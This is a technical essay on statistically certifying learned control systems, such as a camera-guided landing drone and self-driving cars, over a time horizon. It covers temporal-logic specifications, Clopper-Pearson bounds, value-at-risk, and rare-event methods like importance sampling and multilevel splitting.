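# Certifying that a learned system meets its specification over a time horizon, using simulated and predicted inputs

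## What does it mean to certify a learned system over a time horizon?

A learned system, such as a neural network that lands a drone or a language model that answers customers' questions, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Before deploying such a system, someone has to judge how often it will fail, and reading its millions of weights does not help. A *certificate* gives a bound on the probability that the system breaks its specification within a stated period, along with the confidence in that bound and the assumptions under which it holds. Most of the evidence comes from simulated runs, or from predictions of the inputs the system will meet, because real failures are rare, expensive and sometimes fatal. The methods come from control theory, statistics and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs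 and machines.

For example, a drone might land using a camera and a learned controller. The camera takes a picture twenty times a second, and the controller turns each picture into motor commands. One part of the controller estimates where the landing pad is, and another chooses the thrust. A landing takes 1,000 of these control steps, or 50 seconds. During the whole landing, the drone must stay inside a corridor that extends 2 metres from the vertical line above the pad. If it leaves the corridor, the landing has failed.

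The corridor rule is the drone's *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid, which a program can check on the record of a landing. The 1,000 steps are the *horizon*, the period that the certificate covers. For other systems, the natural unit may be hours, missions or, with a language model, queries. A *run*, which papers often call a "rollout", is one complete landing, either in the air or inside a computer. The drone and its surroundings form a *closed loop* because each command moves the drone, which changes the next picture and therefore the next command.

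A *simulator* is any program or learned model that generates runs, or just inputs such as camera images, in place of the real world. Some simulators consist of hand-written equations for rotors and wind. A *world model* is a simulator learned from data that predicts future observations from past observations and actions. The simulator should reproduce the *operating distribution*, the probability distribution of the situations and inputs that the drone meets in real use, such as how often it lands in fog, at dusk or on a wet roof.

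The *failure probability* is the probability that one run, drawn from the operating distribution, violates the specification within the horizon. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write it as the expected value of a function that equals 1 for an unsafe scenario and 0 for a safe one, where the distribution of scenarios depends on the system and its environment. Estimating this probability is a different task from searching for failures, because a single simulated failure can show engineers what to fix but not how often it would happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also treats the search for the most likely failure as a separate task, and links probability estimation to acceptance and certification.

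### Why an error rate per image is not enough

Developers usually test a network on single images, but the error rate per image doesn't determine how many landings fail. Suppose the network that locates the pad gets one test image in 500 wrong. A landing uses 1,000 images, so it has two errors on average. If errors were independent and each one threw the drone out of the corridor, 86% of landings would fail, but neither assumption is sound. If the errors come singly, the drone drifts for a twentieth of a second and corrects itself, and perhaps no landing fails. If they come together, because one landing in 500 happens with the low sun in the lens and every image of it is bad, about one landing in 500 fails.

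In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle with a perception system that sometimes failed to detect it. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75%, then stayed flat. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even when it rarely detected the other vehicle. *The missing link* (2021) addresses the same problem in the safety argument for a perception component. The component handles one frame at a time, but the hazard develops over a sequence of frames. For example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming car produce a wrong estimate of its speed, and then a dangerous left turn. The argument therefore needs an explicit expression that links frame errors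 to hazardous sequences, and this expression can change with the conditions. Some errors hardly matter, so *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) begins its estimate of a vehicle's failure rate by identifying which perception errors can cause a collision, and in which traffic situations.

The closed loop adds a further problem, because an error changes the inputs that follow it. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this problem in a robot that learns by imitating an expert. Small mistakes carry the robot into states that the expert seldom visited, where the network makes more mistakes because the observations are unfamiliar. A test set of images from good landings contains few pictures taken 1.8 metres off the line, which are the ones a straying drone will see.

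In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some control problems, an imitator's error in operation exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. As an illustration of exponential growth, a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre that grows by 1% per step passes 2 metres just before step 1,000. The result holds even when the physical system is stable, so that disturbances die out by themselves, and the expert and imitator are both smooth and deterministic. The proof uses two possible systems that are both consistent with the expert's data. An imitator that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. The theorem concerns worst cases, though, and Simchowitz and colleagues list ways to avoid the exponential growth, including expert data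 that cover a wide enough spread of states and controllers that commit to several actions at a time. For discrete choices, such as the words of a language model, earlier theoretical work had found growth that is at most polynomial.

The union bound gives a sound way to get from steps to a whole run, provided that the step probabilities come from the closed loop itself. Under this rule, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however strongly the events depend on each other. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to extend a guarantee for a short block of steps to a long horizon, so that the bound on the violation probability grows at most linearly with time. The rule is demanding for the drone, because an engineer who wants to promise a violation probability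 of at most 0.001 per landing would need at most one in a million at every step.

### One claim, two probabilities

Most certificates from data have this form:

P_data( p_T ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ, where p_T = P_run( the run violates the specification within T steps )

With confidence at least 1 − δ over the data, the probability that the system fails within horizon T is at most ε. Readers often confuse these two probabilities, which can have serious consequences.

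The inner probability, p_T, describes the drone's landings. It is a property of the drone and its surroundings, and it has a definite value even if nobody runs a test. The outer probability, 1 − δ, is the *confidence level*, which is how often the procedure yields a true bound over repeated draws of the data. It is needed because an engineer computes ε from a finite sample of runs, and a sample that happens to contain too few failures gives an ε that is too low. A firm that issues a hundred certificates at 95% confidence should expect about five to be false, without knowing which.

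*Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) gives an example in which a system satisfies its specification with probability at least 0.93, and this statement itself holds with probability at least 0.96. A drone could fail seven landings in every hundred and still be consistent with this certificate, so it would be wrong to call it "96% safe".

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) separates the two uses of probability from the start and explains why confidence is easier to improve than ε. In the sampling method it describes, the required number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so an engineer can choose a δ as small as 10⁻¹⁰ without many more samples. A certificate with 99.9999% confidence may therefore still have a poor ε, which is the value that passengers, or the people under a drone, should ask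 about.

They should ask about the unit as well. Suppose that the drone's failure probability is 0.001 per landing, that landings are independent, and that the risk is spread evenly over the steps:

| Period | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One control step | 0.000001 |
| One landing | 0.001 |
| One hour of landing time (72 landings) | 0.07 |
| 1,000 landings | 0.63 |
| 5,000 landings | 0.993 |

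The probability of at least one failure in 1,000 landings is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. All five rows describe the same drone, though a seller and a regulator would probably quote different ones. The calculation assumes that landings are independent, which is not quite true, since a fleet shares its software and often its weather. The expected number of failures in 1,000 landings is still one, but the failures tend to come in batches.

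Published safety thresholds come in different units too. He and colleagues cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for self-driving cars. Comparing these figures requires converting them to a common unit, and to do that we need to know how long a flight lasts or how many items a robot handles in a day.

### Checking a specification on a run

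A failure count needs a rule that decides, for every recorded run, whether it failed. Engineers often write the rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. Its two main operators are "always", written G, and "eventually", written F, each with a time interval attached. With d_t for the drone's distance in metres from the centre line at step t, the corridor rule becomes:

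φ = G[1,1000] ( 2 − d_t ≥ 0 )

A program can check this formula and return yes or no. It can also return a *robustness score*, which measures how far the run is from violation. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) sets out the standard recursive definition: "always" takes the minimum over the interval, "eventually" takes the maximum, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" the larger, and "not" flips the sign. For the drone, the score is the minimum of 2 − d_t over the landing. A run that strays 1.6 metres at its worst moment scores 0.4, and one that strays 2.3 metres scores −0.3. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score that it violates it, a property that *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) states as a theorem.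 (At exactly zero, conventions differ.)

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) treats the score as an approximate signed distance, the amount by which the record could change before the verdict flips. With a score of 0.4, the drone could have been up to 0.4 metres further out at every step and still have passed. The score therefore distinguishes landings that barely pass from those that pass comfortably, which a count of failures cannot do. It is also quick to compute, since the algorithm in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler) runs in time linear in the length of the record. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) provides a software library that monitors such formulas on robots.

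The drone formula doesn't require the drone to land, so a drone that hovers on the centre line for 50 seconds gets a perfect score. The fix is to add "and eventually the height h_t is below 0.1 metres", written F[1,1000] ( 0.1 − h_t ≥ 0 ). But height cannot be negative, so this second part can never score more than 0.1. Since "and" takes the smaller score, the combined score is also capped at 0.1, however much room the drone had in the corridor. Engineers usually have to rescale the parts to make the combined score informative.

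For a learned system, the distance d_t must be the drone's true distance, taken from the simulator's internal state or an outside tracking system, because the controller's own estimate may be the source of the failure. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) accordingly defines safety by a set of unsafe states that the whole system, consisting of the physical plant, the controller and the perception module, must avoid.

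### Kinds of guarantee

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, distinguish three sorts of guarantee. A *deterministic* guarantee excludes failure altogether: from no permitted starting point, in no permitted wind, does the drone leave the corridor. A *probabilistic* guarantee excludes it with a certain probability. A *statistical* guarantee has the two-probability form above, and they rank it as the weakest, because the bound itself may be false. They consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice, since the environment is uncertain, and see no practical methods for tight probabilistic ones. That leaves the statistical kind. (The labels are not uniform. He and colleagues use "provable probabilistic safety" for any proof that the failure rate lies below a threshold, including proofs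 by sampling.)

A probabilistic guarantee requires a model of the system that is assumed to be correct. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) assume that they know the system's physics and the probability that a command misfires. They can then calculate the probability of failure within k steps recursively. It is 1 if the current state is a failure, 0 if it is not and no steps remain, and otherwise the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of failure within k − 1 steps. Because there are infinitely many starting states, they group states into boxes and compute an upper bound for each box. The bound covers the worst starting state in the box, and it needs no confidence level because it doesn't rely on sampling. They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart and on a pendulum, neither of which involves camera input.

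A probability can also come from a *barrier certificate*, a function of the system's state whose expected growth per step is limited. For the drone, the function might be low near the centre line and high outside the corridor. If it starts low and cannot grow fast on average, the drone is unlikely to reach the high region within 1,000 steps. Samari and colleagues point out that failing to find such a function does not show whether the system is safe. They also describe how data can support a deterministic guarantee if the system has no randomness and the relevant functions change only at a limited rate between neighbouring points. The samples must then cover a grid, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is several hundred thousand for a modest camera image.

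Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue, mostly on grounds of scale, that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees for learned components. Methods that compute approximate bounds on a network's behaviour handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in real use have millions. Testing can handle large networks, but the usual coverage measures correlate only weakly with defects. Failures are also so easy to find that nobody can plausibly claim a network is perfect, as engineers sometimes can for conventional safety software. Their conclusion seems too strong as a blanket statement, since proofs exist for the pole and the pendulum. It is much harder to dispute for large networks in open surroundings, and two years later He and colleagues still knew of no way to establish that a self-driving car will never crash.

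Bensalem and colleagues want an analysis of recorded operating data that can tell, with high probability, whether a system will run without failure "in the next hour". They propose analysing and testing the whole system first, with the help of simulation, and then analysing the learned component by itself. For the component, they suggest a runtime monitor, a program that checks every input to the network and warns when the network might be wrong. The monitor sorts the network's past responses into boxes of good and bad behaviour and compares each new response with them. This gives bounds on how often the verdict inside a box is wrong and how often the monitor is wrong about whether a new input belongs to a known box.

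They leave combining these bounds to future work. Even the combined bound would be an error rate per input, so extending it to an hour of flight would still require dealing with correlated errors and closed loops. They say that an average error rate for the component is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system, but that otherwise the analysis needs a claim about each particular input. They do not settle whether, or how, guarantees for components can be combined into a guarantee for the system.

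### Before the flight and during it

Engineers can compute a certificate before deployment, for all future landings, or during operation, for the landing in progress. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues call these offline and online verification in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024). Online verification uses what the system has observed so far in the run. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), the task is to calculate from these observations the probability that the run will violate its specification.

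The two failure probabilities can be very different and both be correct. Over all landings, the drone may fail once in 1,000. At step 600 of one landing, when it is 1.7 metres off the line in a rising wind, its chance of failing may be one in three. The first probability is useful for deciding whether to sell the drone, and the second for deciding whether to abort the landing.

Online methods often rely on *conformal prediction*, which uses past prediction errors to calculate an error margin that holds with a chosen probability for the next case. The past errors come from *calibration data*, runs that engineers keep out of training and use only to measure prediction error. The standard method gives a single probability, averaged over the random draw of both the calibration data and the new run. Lindemann and colleagues also describe a variant that treats the two draws separately, as in the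 formula above.

### What the number rests on

A certificate covers only the failures that its specification rules out, however many simulations support it. For example, a bound on the probability that a drone leaves its corridor does not cover the drone landing on a child inside the corridor.

The bound in a certificate depends on the assumed operating distribution. If the certificate assumes that one landing in a hundred happens in fog, the bound does not apply to a drone used by the sea that lands in fog more often. Part of the distribution may also react to the system. He and colleagues distinguish conditions such as weather, which do not respond to the system, from people who may actively try to defeat its safety measures. For such people, they recommend assuming a reasonable worst case.

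When the runs are simulated, the certificate depends on the simulator. The *simulator gap* is the difference, under a stated measure, between what the simulator and the real world produce. He and colleagues warn that simulation may underestimate the risk because of this gap. Adding more simulated runs narrows the statistical uncertainty but does not reduce the gap.

The certificate also depends on the system staying the same. Bensalem and colleagues describe the engineering of learned components as iterative and aimed at continuous improvement, which fits poorly with a bound that applies only to one set of weights, one camera and one airframe. A software update may well make the drone safer, but the old certificate gives no evidence of that.

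## How is a failure probability bounded from simulated runs?

The simplest evidence for a certificate is a count of failures. An engineer simulates n landings, each with its own random wind, light and starting position, and counts the k landings in which the drone leaves its corridor. Assume for now that simulated landings fail exactly as often as real ones. Chance is then the only source of error. For example, a drone that fails on average once in 500 landings still has about a 14% chance of completing 1,000 simulated landings without a failure.

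### The binomial bound

If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the number of failures K follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

B(k; n, p) = P(K ≤ k) = Σ_{j=0..k} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) counts the ways to choose which j of the n runs fail. For a given k, this chance shrinks as p grows, because a worse drone is less likely to fail so seldom. The upper bound is the largest failure probability under which the observed count, or a lower one, would still have a chance of at least δ:

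p̄ = max { q : B(k; n, q) ≥ δ }

Clopper and Pearson published this construction in 1934. For any true p, the bound falls below p only when the count k is so low that B(k; n, p) < δ, and counts that low have a combined probability of less than δ. The bound is therefore false at most a fraction δ of the time.

If no run fails, the sum has a single term, (1 − q)^n, and the bound becomes 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 landings without a failure, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the drone fails in at most 0.1% of its landings.

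| Failures in 3,000 landings | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 |

A single failure raises the bound by more than half. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% at the same bound of 0.001 takes only about 13,800 failure-free landings instead of 3,000.

The engineer must fix n in advance. Suppose the true failure probability is exactly 0.001, and the engineer sees one failure in the first 3,000 landings and decides to continue to 4,750, where one failure is few enough to support a bound of 0.001. This second chance raises the probability of a wrong verdict from 5% to about 7.6%, and further chances would raise it more. If the engineer repairs the controller after a failure, the count restarts from zero.

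### Why the size of the network doesn't matter

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) treats the simulator as a random number generator that returns one number per run. The bound depends only on the number of runs, the number of failures, and δ, so a controller with ten billion weights gets the same bound from 3,000 landings without a failure as one with ten weights. The method also works with contact, friction and other abrupt physics, and it applies when the simulator is a learned world model or when a real robot repeating its task in a laboratory replaces the simulator.

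Vincent and colleagues must assume that the simulator exactly reproduces the random behaviour the robot will meet, including the uncertainty in its starting conditions and physical parameters. They must also assume that successive runs are independent draws from the same distribution. They concede that neither assumption will hold exactly in practice, and they calculate how much an inaccurate simulator reduces confidence in a bound.

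The bound assumes independence only between runs, so bad images can cluster within a run without invalidating it. Such clusters make a per-image error rate hard to interpret, but here a failed landing counts once, whether the sun spoiled all 1,000 images or a single bad image caused the failure.

The drawback of this generality is that the bound uses almost no information. An engineer who knows the physics of the drone, or has proved that it recovers from any gust below 8 metres per second, cannot use that knowledge to tighten the bound.

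### From a bound to a test

A regulator may only want to know whether the failure probability is below some limit, say 0.001. It can accept the drone if the upper bound p̄ is no higher than that limit. Vincent and colleagues prove that a system whose true failure probability exceeds the limit passes this test with probability at most δ.

δ bounds the chance that an unacceptable system passes. It doesn't bound the share of accepted systems that are unacceptable, because that share depends on what firms submit. If a firm submits 1,000 designs that are all slightly over the limit, around 50 will pass at 95% confidence, and all 50 will be unacceptable.

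The test also rejects many systems that meet the limit. With 3,000 landings and a limit of 0.001, the drone passes only if every landing succeeds. A drone with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, passes 22% of the time. At 0.0001, a tenth of the limit, it passes 74% of the time. To pass reliably, a developer needs either a failure probability far below the limit or far more runs.

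Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, on three simple bodies called the Half Cheetah, the Swimmer and the Ant. They ran a fixed plan of movements 10,000 times to closely estimate the true value of each quantity. They then computed each bound 1,000 times with δ = 0.2, using a fresh batch of 100 runs each time. Each bound held in at least 80% of the batches, as the theorems require. They also tested 20 random plans for the Ant to see whether its body stayed within a set height range in at least 70% of runs. With ten runs per test, a plan passes if at most one run fails. Every plan that missed the 70% standard passed less than 20% of the time.

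The experimental conditions were easy because the plans lasted 20 steps, the physics was deterministic, and all the randomness came from the starting position. In the failure-bound experiment, the Ant didn't fail at all until the usual starting noise was tripled. But the guarantee rests on the proofs, so the experiments mainly confirm that the theory and the code agree.

### How far the drone strays

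Engineers can learn more from the same runs by measuring how badly each one went. For the drone, the measure could be its greatest distance from the centre line, which is 2 metres minus the run's robustness score. The *value-at-risk* at level τ, a term from finance, is the value that a run's measurement is at or below with probability τ. For the drone at τ = 0.999, it is the distance that only one landing in a thousand exceeds.

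Vincent and colleagues sort the n observed costs and use the k-th smallest as the bound, where k is the smallest index for which B(k − 1; n, τ) ≥ 1 − δ. At 95% confidence and τ = 0.999, this needs at least 2,995 runs, and with 3,000 the rule picks the largest cost. If the worst of 3,000 landings strayed 1.4 metres, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of landings stay within 1.4 metres. Counting failures would have supported only the claim that the same percentage stay within 2 metres. With τ = 0.99 instead, the rule picks roughly the twentieth-largest distance.

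Value-at-risk places no limit on the remaining landings, which might stray 3 metres or 300. The *conditional value-at-risk* includes them by averaging the cost over the worst fraction 1 − τ of runs. Bounding this average requires a known maximum cost, because a sample can never rule out a tiny chance of a cost large enough to dominate it. It also requires many more runs. By the formula of Vincent and colleagues, a bound at 95% confidence on the average over the worst one in a thousand landings needs at least 1.5 million landings before it falls below the known maximum. The value-at-risk bound, which statisticians have used since 1945, seems the better choice for most certificates, provided that a separate argument addresses how bad the worst cases can be.

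### Choosing the best of many controllers

Developers usually train several controllers, test them all and certify the one with the best result. Choosing a controller this way makes its bound less reliable. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical controllers, each tested on its own batch of runs. The bounds differ only by luck, and the lowest comes from the luckiest batch. If each bound holds with probability 1 − δ, the lowest of m bounds may hold with a probability of only (1 − δ)^m, which is 36% for twenty controllers with 95% bounds.

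The correction is to compute each bound at a higher confidence level, with an error rate of

δ' = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

For an overall confidence of 95% across twenty controllers, each bound must hold with 99.74% confidence. This raises the bound on the failure probability of a controller with 3,000 landings and no failures from 0.001 to 0.002. If the developer tests all the controllers on the same simulated winds, their results are not independent, and the developer uses a slightly stricter correction, δ/m, instead.

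Vincent and colleagues showed this effect with a simulated robot hand. They generated 20 plans for flipping an egg of uncertain density and friction, ran each plan 30 times, and chose the plan with the lowest value-at-risk bound. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bound met the 80% confidence target, but the uncorrected bound did not.

A developer can also avoid the correction by choosing a controller on one set of runs and certifying it on a fresh set. This often takes less simulation, since only the chosen controller needs the long test. The method fails if the developer dislikes the result and goes back to choose again. Tuning a controller over months against the same 3,000 simulated landings causes a similar problem, and m is then hard to determine.

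Engineers also face many comparisons at once when they set requirements for a component. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) asked how large a camera system's errors can be before the whole system fails too often. For a controller that balances a pendulum using a camera, plain sampling took 10,000 runs at each of 441 combinations of error sizes, or 4.4 million in total. A statistical model that shares information between neighbouring combinations found most of the acceptable ones with 5,000 runs. It needs fewer runs because it assumes that similar error sizes give similar failure probabilities, an assumption the binomial bound does not make.

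### When failures are rare

Counting failures in simulated runs works well for systems that fail often. In *TeraSim* (2025), about 6,000 simulated episodes were enough to estimate a rate of 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. That is over 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. Failure rates are much harder to measure when failures are rare. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in front of it and random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. By the binomial bound, its crash probability in this scenario is below 0.0015 at 95% confidence, which is a weak bound because trucks encounter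 this manoeuvre every day.

Estimating a small failure probability p from N runs gives a typical relative error of √((1 − p)/(Np)). Reducing that error to 10% therefore takes about 100/p runs. For p = 10⁻⁶, that is 10⁸ runs, or 158 years of simulated landings.

Showing that p is *below* 10⁻⁶ is easier and takes about 3 million landings without a failure. But a drone whose true failure probability is 10⁻⁶ has only a 5% chance of completing that many. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make failures more common in simulation and then correct for the increase.

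### Importance sampling

Let x stand for everything random in a landing, such as the starting position, the gusts and the light. The operating distribution gives x a density f(x). *Importance sampling* draws x from a different density g(x), the *proposal*, under which failures happen often. Each failure then counts with a weight called the *likelihood ratio*:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(x_i) I(x_i), where w(x) = f(x)/g(x)

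Here I(x) is 1 if the landing fails and 0 otherwise. The weights correct for sampling from g instead of f, because the expected value of w(x) I(x) under g is ∫ (f/g) · I · g dx = ∫ f · I dx, which is the true failure probability. This equality holds only if g gives some probability to every failing x that can occur in reality.

For the drone, suppose that a violent gust occurs in one landing in 100,000 and that half of those landings fail, so the failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶. An engineer who puts a violent gust into half of 1,000 simulated landings will see about 250 failures. Each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is 250 × 2 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶. Its relative error is about 5.5%, and plain sampling would need 67 million landings to match that.

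The ideal proposal draws only failing scenarios, in proportion to how likely they are in reality. Every weight then equals p, and a single run gives the exact answer. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing p. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) approached it with the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly draws scenarios, keeps the most dangerous few per cent, and shifts the proposal towards them. They tested a self-driving system on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian highway with five other vehicles, whose behaviour they had learned from recorded traffic. The method produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. In one comparison at 100,000 runs each, it cut the standard error from 14 to 9 in a million, for an event with a probability of around 12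 in a million. This reduction is useful, but far too small to make probabilities of 10⁻⁸ measurable.

Five years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding traffic to endanger the car under test. The other vehicles drive normally most of the time, but selected ones make a dangerous move at selected moments, with a learned probability. Learning when to do this is difficult because so little of the data is relevant to crashes, so they discarded the uncritical moments, 99.3% of all steps in one experiment, and trained on the rest. On a two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to a set precision took 1.9 × 10⁸ tests with ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 9.1 × 10⁴ with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Across their experiments, including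 some with a real car on a test track among virtual vehicles, they report speed-ups of 10³ to 10⁵. They also ran more than 200 million ordinary tests to check that the crash rates from the two methods agreed, which few developers could do for every system.

Long horizons make the weights hard to control, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. A ratio of 1.01 at every one of 1,000 steps multiplies to about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 to about 0.00004. A few runs with huge weights can then dominate the estimate. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) warn in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* that a badly chosen proposal can give a less precise estimate than plain sampling.

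One remedy is to change as little of the natural behaviour as possible. In the driving test of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), only one principal vehicle at a time departs from natural behaviour, so every other vehicle contributes a ratio of exactly 1. Another remedy is to let the proposal depend on the current state, so that it pushes only drones that are already near the edge of the corridor. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports that this was more accurate than plain sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling on four systems that make sequences of decisions.

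### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, which engineers also call subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It needs a score that measures how close a run came to failing, such as the drone's greatest distance from the centre line.

1. Simulate 10,000 ordinary landings and find the distance that the worst 10% exceed, say 0.7 metres. The chance of passing this level is about 0.1.
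2. Use those 1,000 worst landings as seeds for 10,000 new ones. A Markov chain, a random process in which each draw starts from the one before, makes small changes to the gusts and light of a seed. It accepts or rejects each change so that the new landings follow the operating distribution restricted to landings that stray beyond 0.7 metres.
3. Find the distance that the worst 10% of the new landings exceed, say 1.1 metres. This is the next level.
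4. Repeat until the level reaches 2 metres, the edge of the corridor, and multiply the probabilities together.

The multiplication is exact, since straying 2 metres requires first straying 0.7 and then 1.1 metres:

P(D > 2) = P(D > 0.7) × P(D > 1.1 | D > 0.7) × … × P(D > 2 | D > last level)

Six levels with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. In the ideal case, where the levels are fixed and all 10,000 runs at each level are independent, each level contributes a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009. The six levels add up to 0.0054, and the square root gives a relative error of about 7%. This takes 60,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 185 million for the same precision. The error is larger with real chains, because each new landing resembles the one it came from.

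In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify the score as the weak point of the method. Distance works for a drone in the wind, but for many learned systems nobody knows how to measure closeness to failure. Wang and colleagues replace the hand-made score with one learned from labelled examples of failures and successes. In a test on misread handwritten digits, where brute-force sampling could supply the true failure rate, the learned score reduced the average error by a factor of 400 to 500 compared with classical splitting, which had consistently overestimated the rate. The learned score requires examples of failure, which a developer with a very reliable system may not have.

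*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines a sequence of levels with importance sampling. It uses the levels to build a mixture of proposal distributions, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ on numerical examples.

### Failures that the search misses

Both techniques concentrate their runs where failures seem likely, and both can miss failures elsewhere. In the earlier example, the engineer simulated 500 landings with violent gusts and 500 without. Suppose the drone also fails in one calm landing in 10,000, when low sun blinds the camera. The true failure probability is then about 10⁻⁴. But there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 calm landings includes such a failure, and the engineer would then report 5 × 10⁻⁶ with an error of 5.5%. That estimate is about 20 times too low, and the reported error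 doesn't account for the missed failures.

The method is still mathematically unbiased. In the remaining 5% of cases, a sun failure turns up with a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 0.002, which is 20 times too high. The errors cancel only when averaged over many repetitions of the study, so an engineer who does it once can't rely on them cancelling.

Splitting would also miss the failures caused by the sun. If the drone stays on the centre line until the moment of blinding, sunny landings score well unless they fail. The first level therefore keeps the windiest landings, the next keeps the windiest of those, and the sunny landings are discarded. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe how samples can become trapped in this way when a system can fail in several ways, and choose the levels so that samples are kept in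 several directions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports a related instability in importance sampling.

The same problem appears with commercial software. Warner and colleagues tried two search methods on the truck that never crashed in 2,000 ordinary runs. One trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to add noise to the truck's perception, and it caused a collision in 95% of 300 runs. But these collisions all followed a similar pattern and required very improbable noise. Because the 95% rate was measured under attack, it puts almost no limit on the crash rate on the road. The other method repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its samples. It found nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more probable. In four of the nine, by the time the truck needed to brake, braking could no longer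 prevent the collision.

Older results may also show signs of missed failures. When O'Kelly and colleagues tested a camera-based driving system, importance sampling gave a lower estimate than plain sampling at all four danger thresholds. At one threshold, importance sampling gave 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and plain sampling gave 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. The four comparisons share their runs, so this could be chance. Feng and colleagues found a clearer case in their own work. When they trained the hostile traffic on data from its own changing behaviour, the test underestimated the crash rate, and they had to collect the training data with a fixed behaviour instead.

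### A guarantee for weighted runs

A certificate needs a bound, and the binomial one no longer applies, because weighted runs do not simply count as 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. They draw a fraction α of the runs from the suspicious region and the rest from the operating distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With Z̄ for the average weighted failure and V for the sample variance, the following holds with confidence 1 − δ:

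p ≤ Z̄ + √( 2V ln(2/δ)/N ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / ( 3(N − 1)(1 − α) )

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its height within limits for 5 seconds. With a million runs and δ = 10⁻⁶, the new bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound from plain sampling was 0.0143, while the true failure probability was about 0.0137. The quadrotor failed in more than 1% of flights, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when failures are rare.

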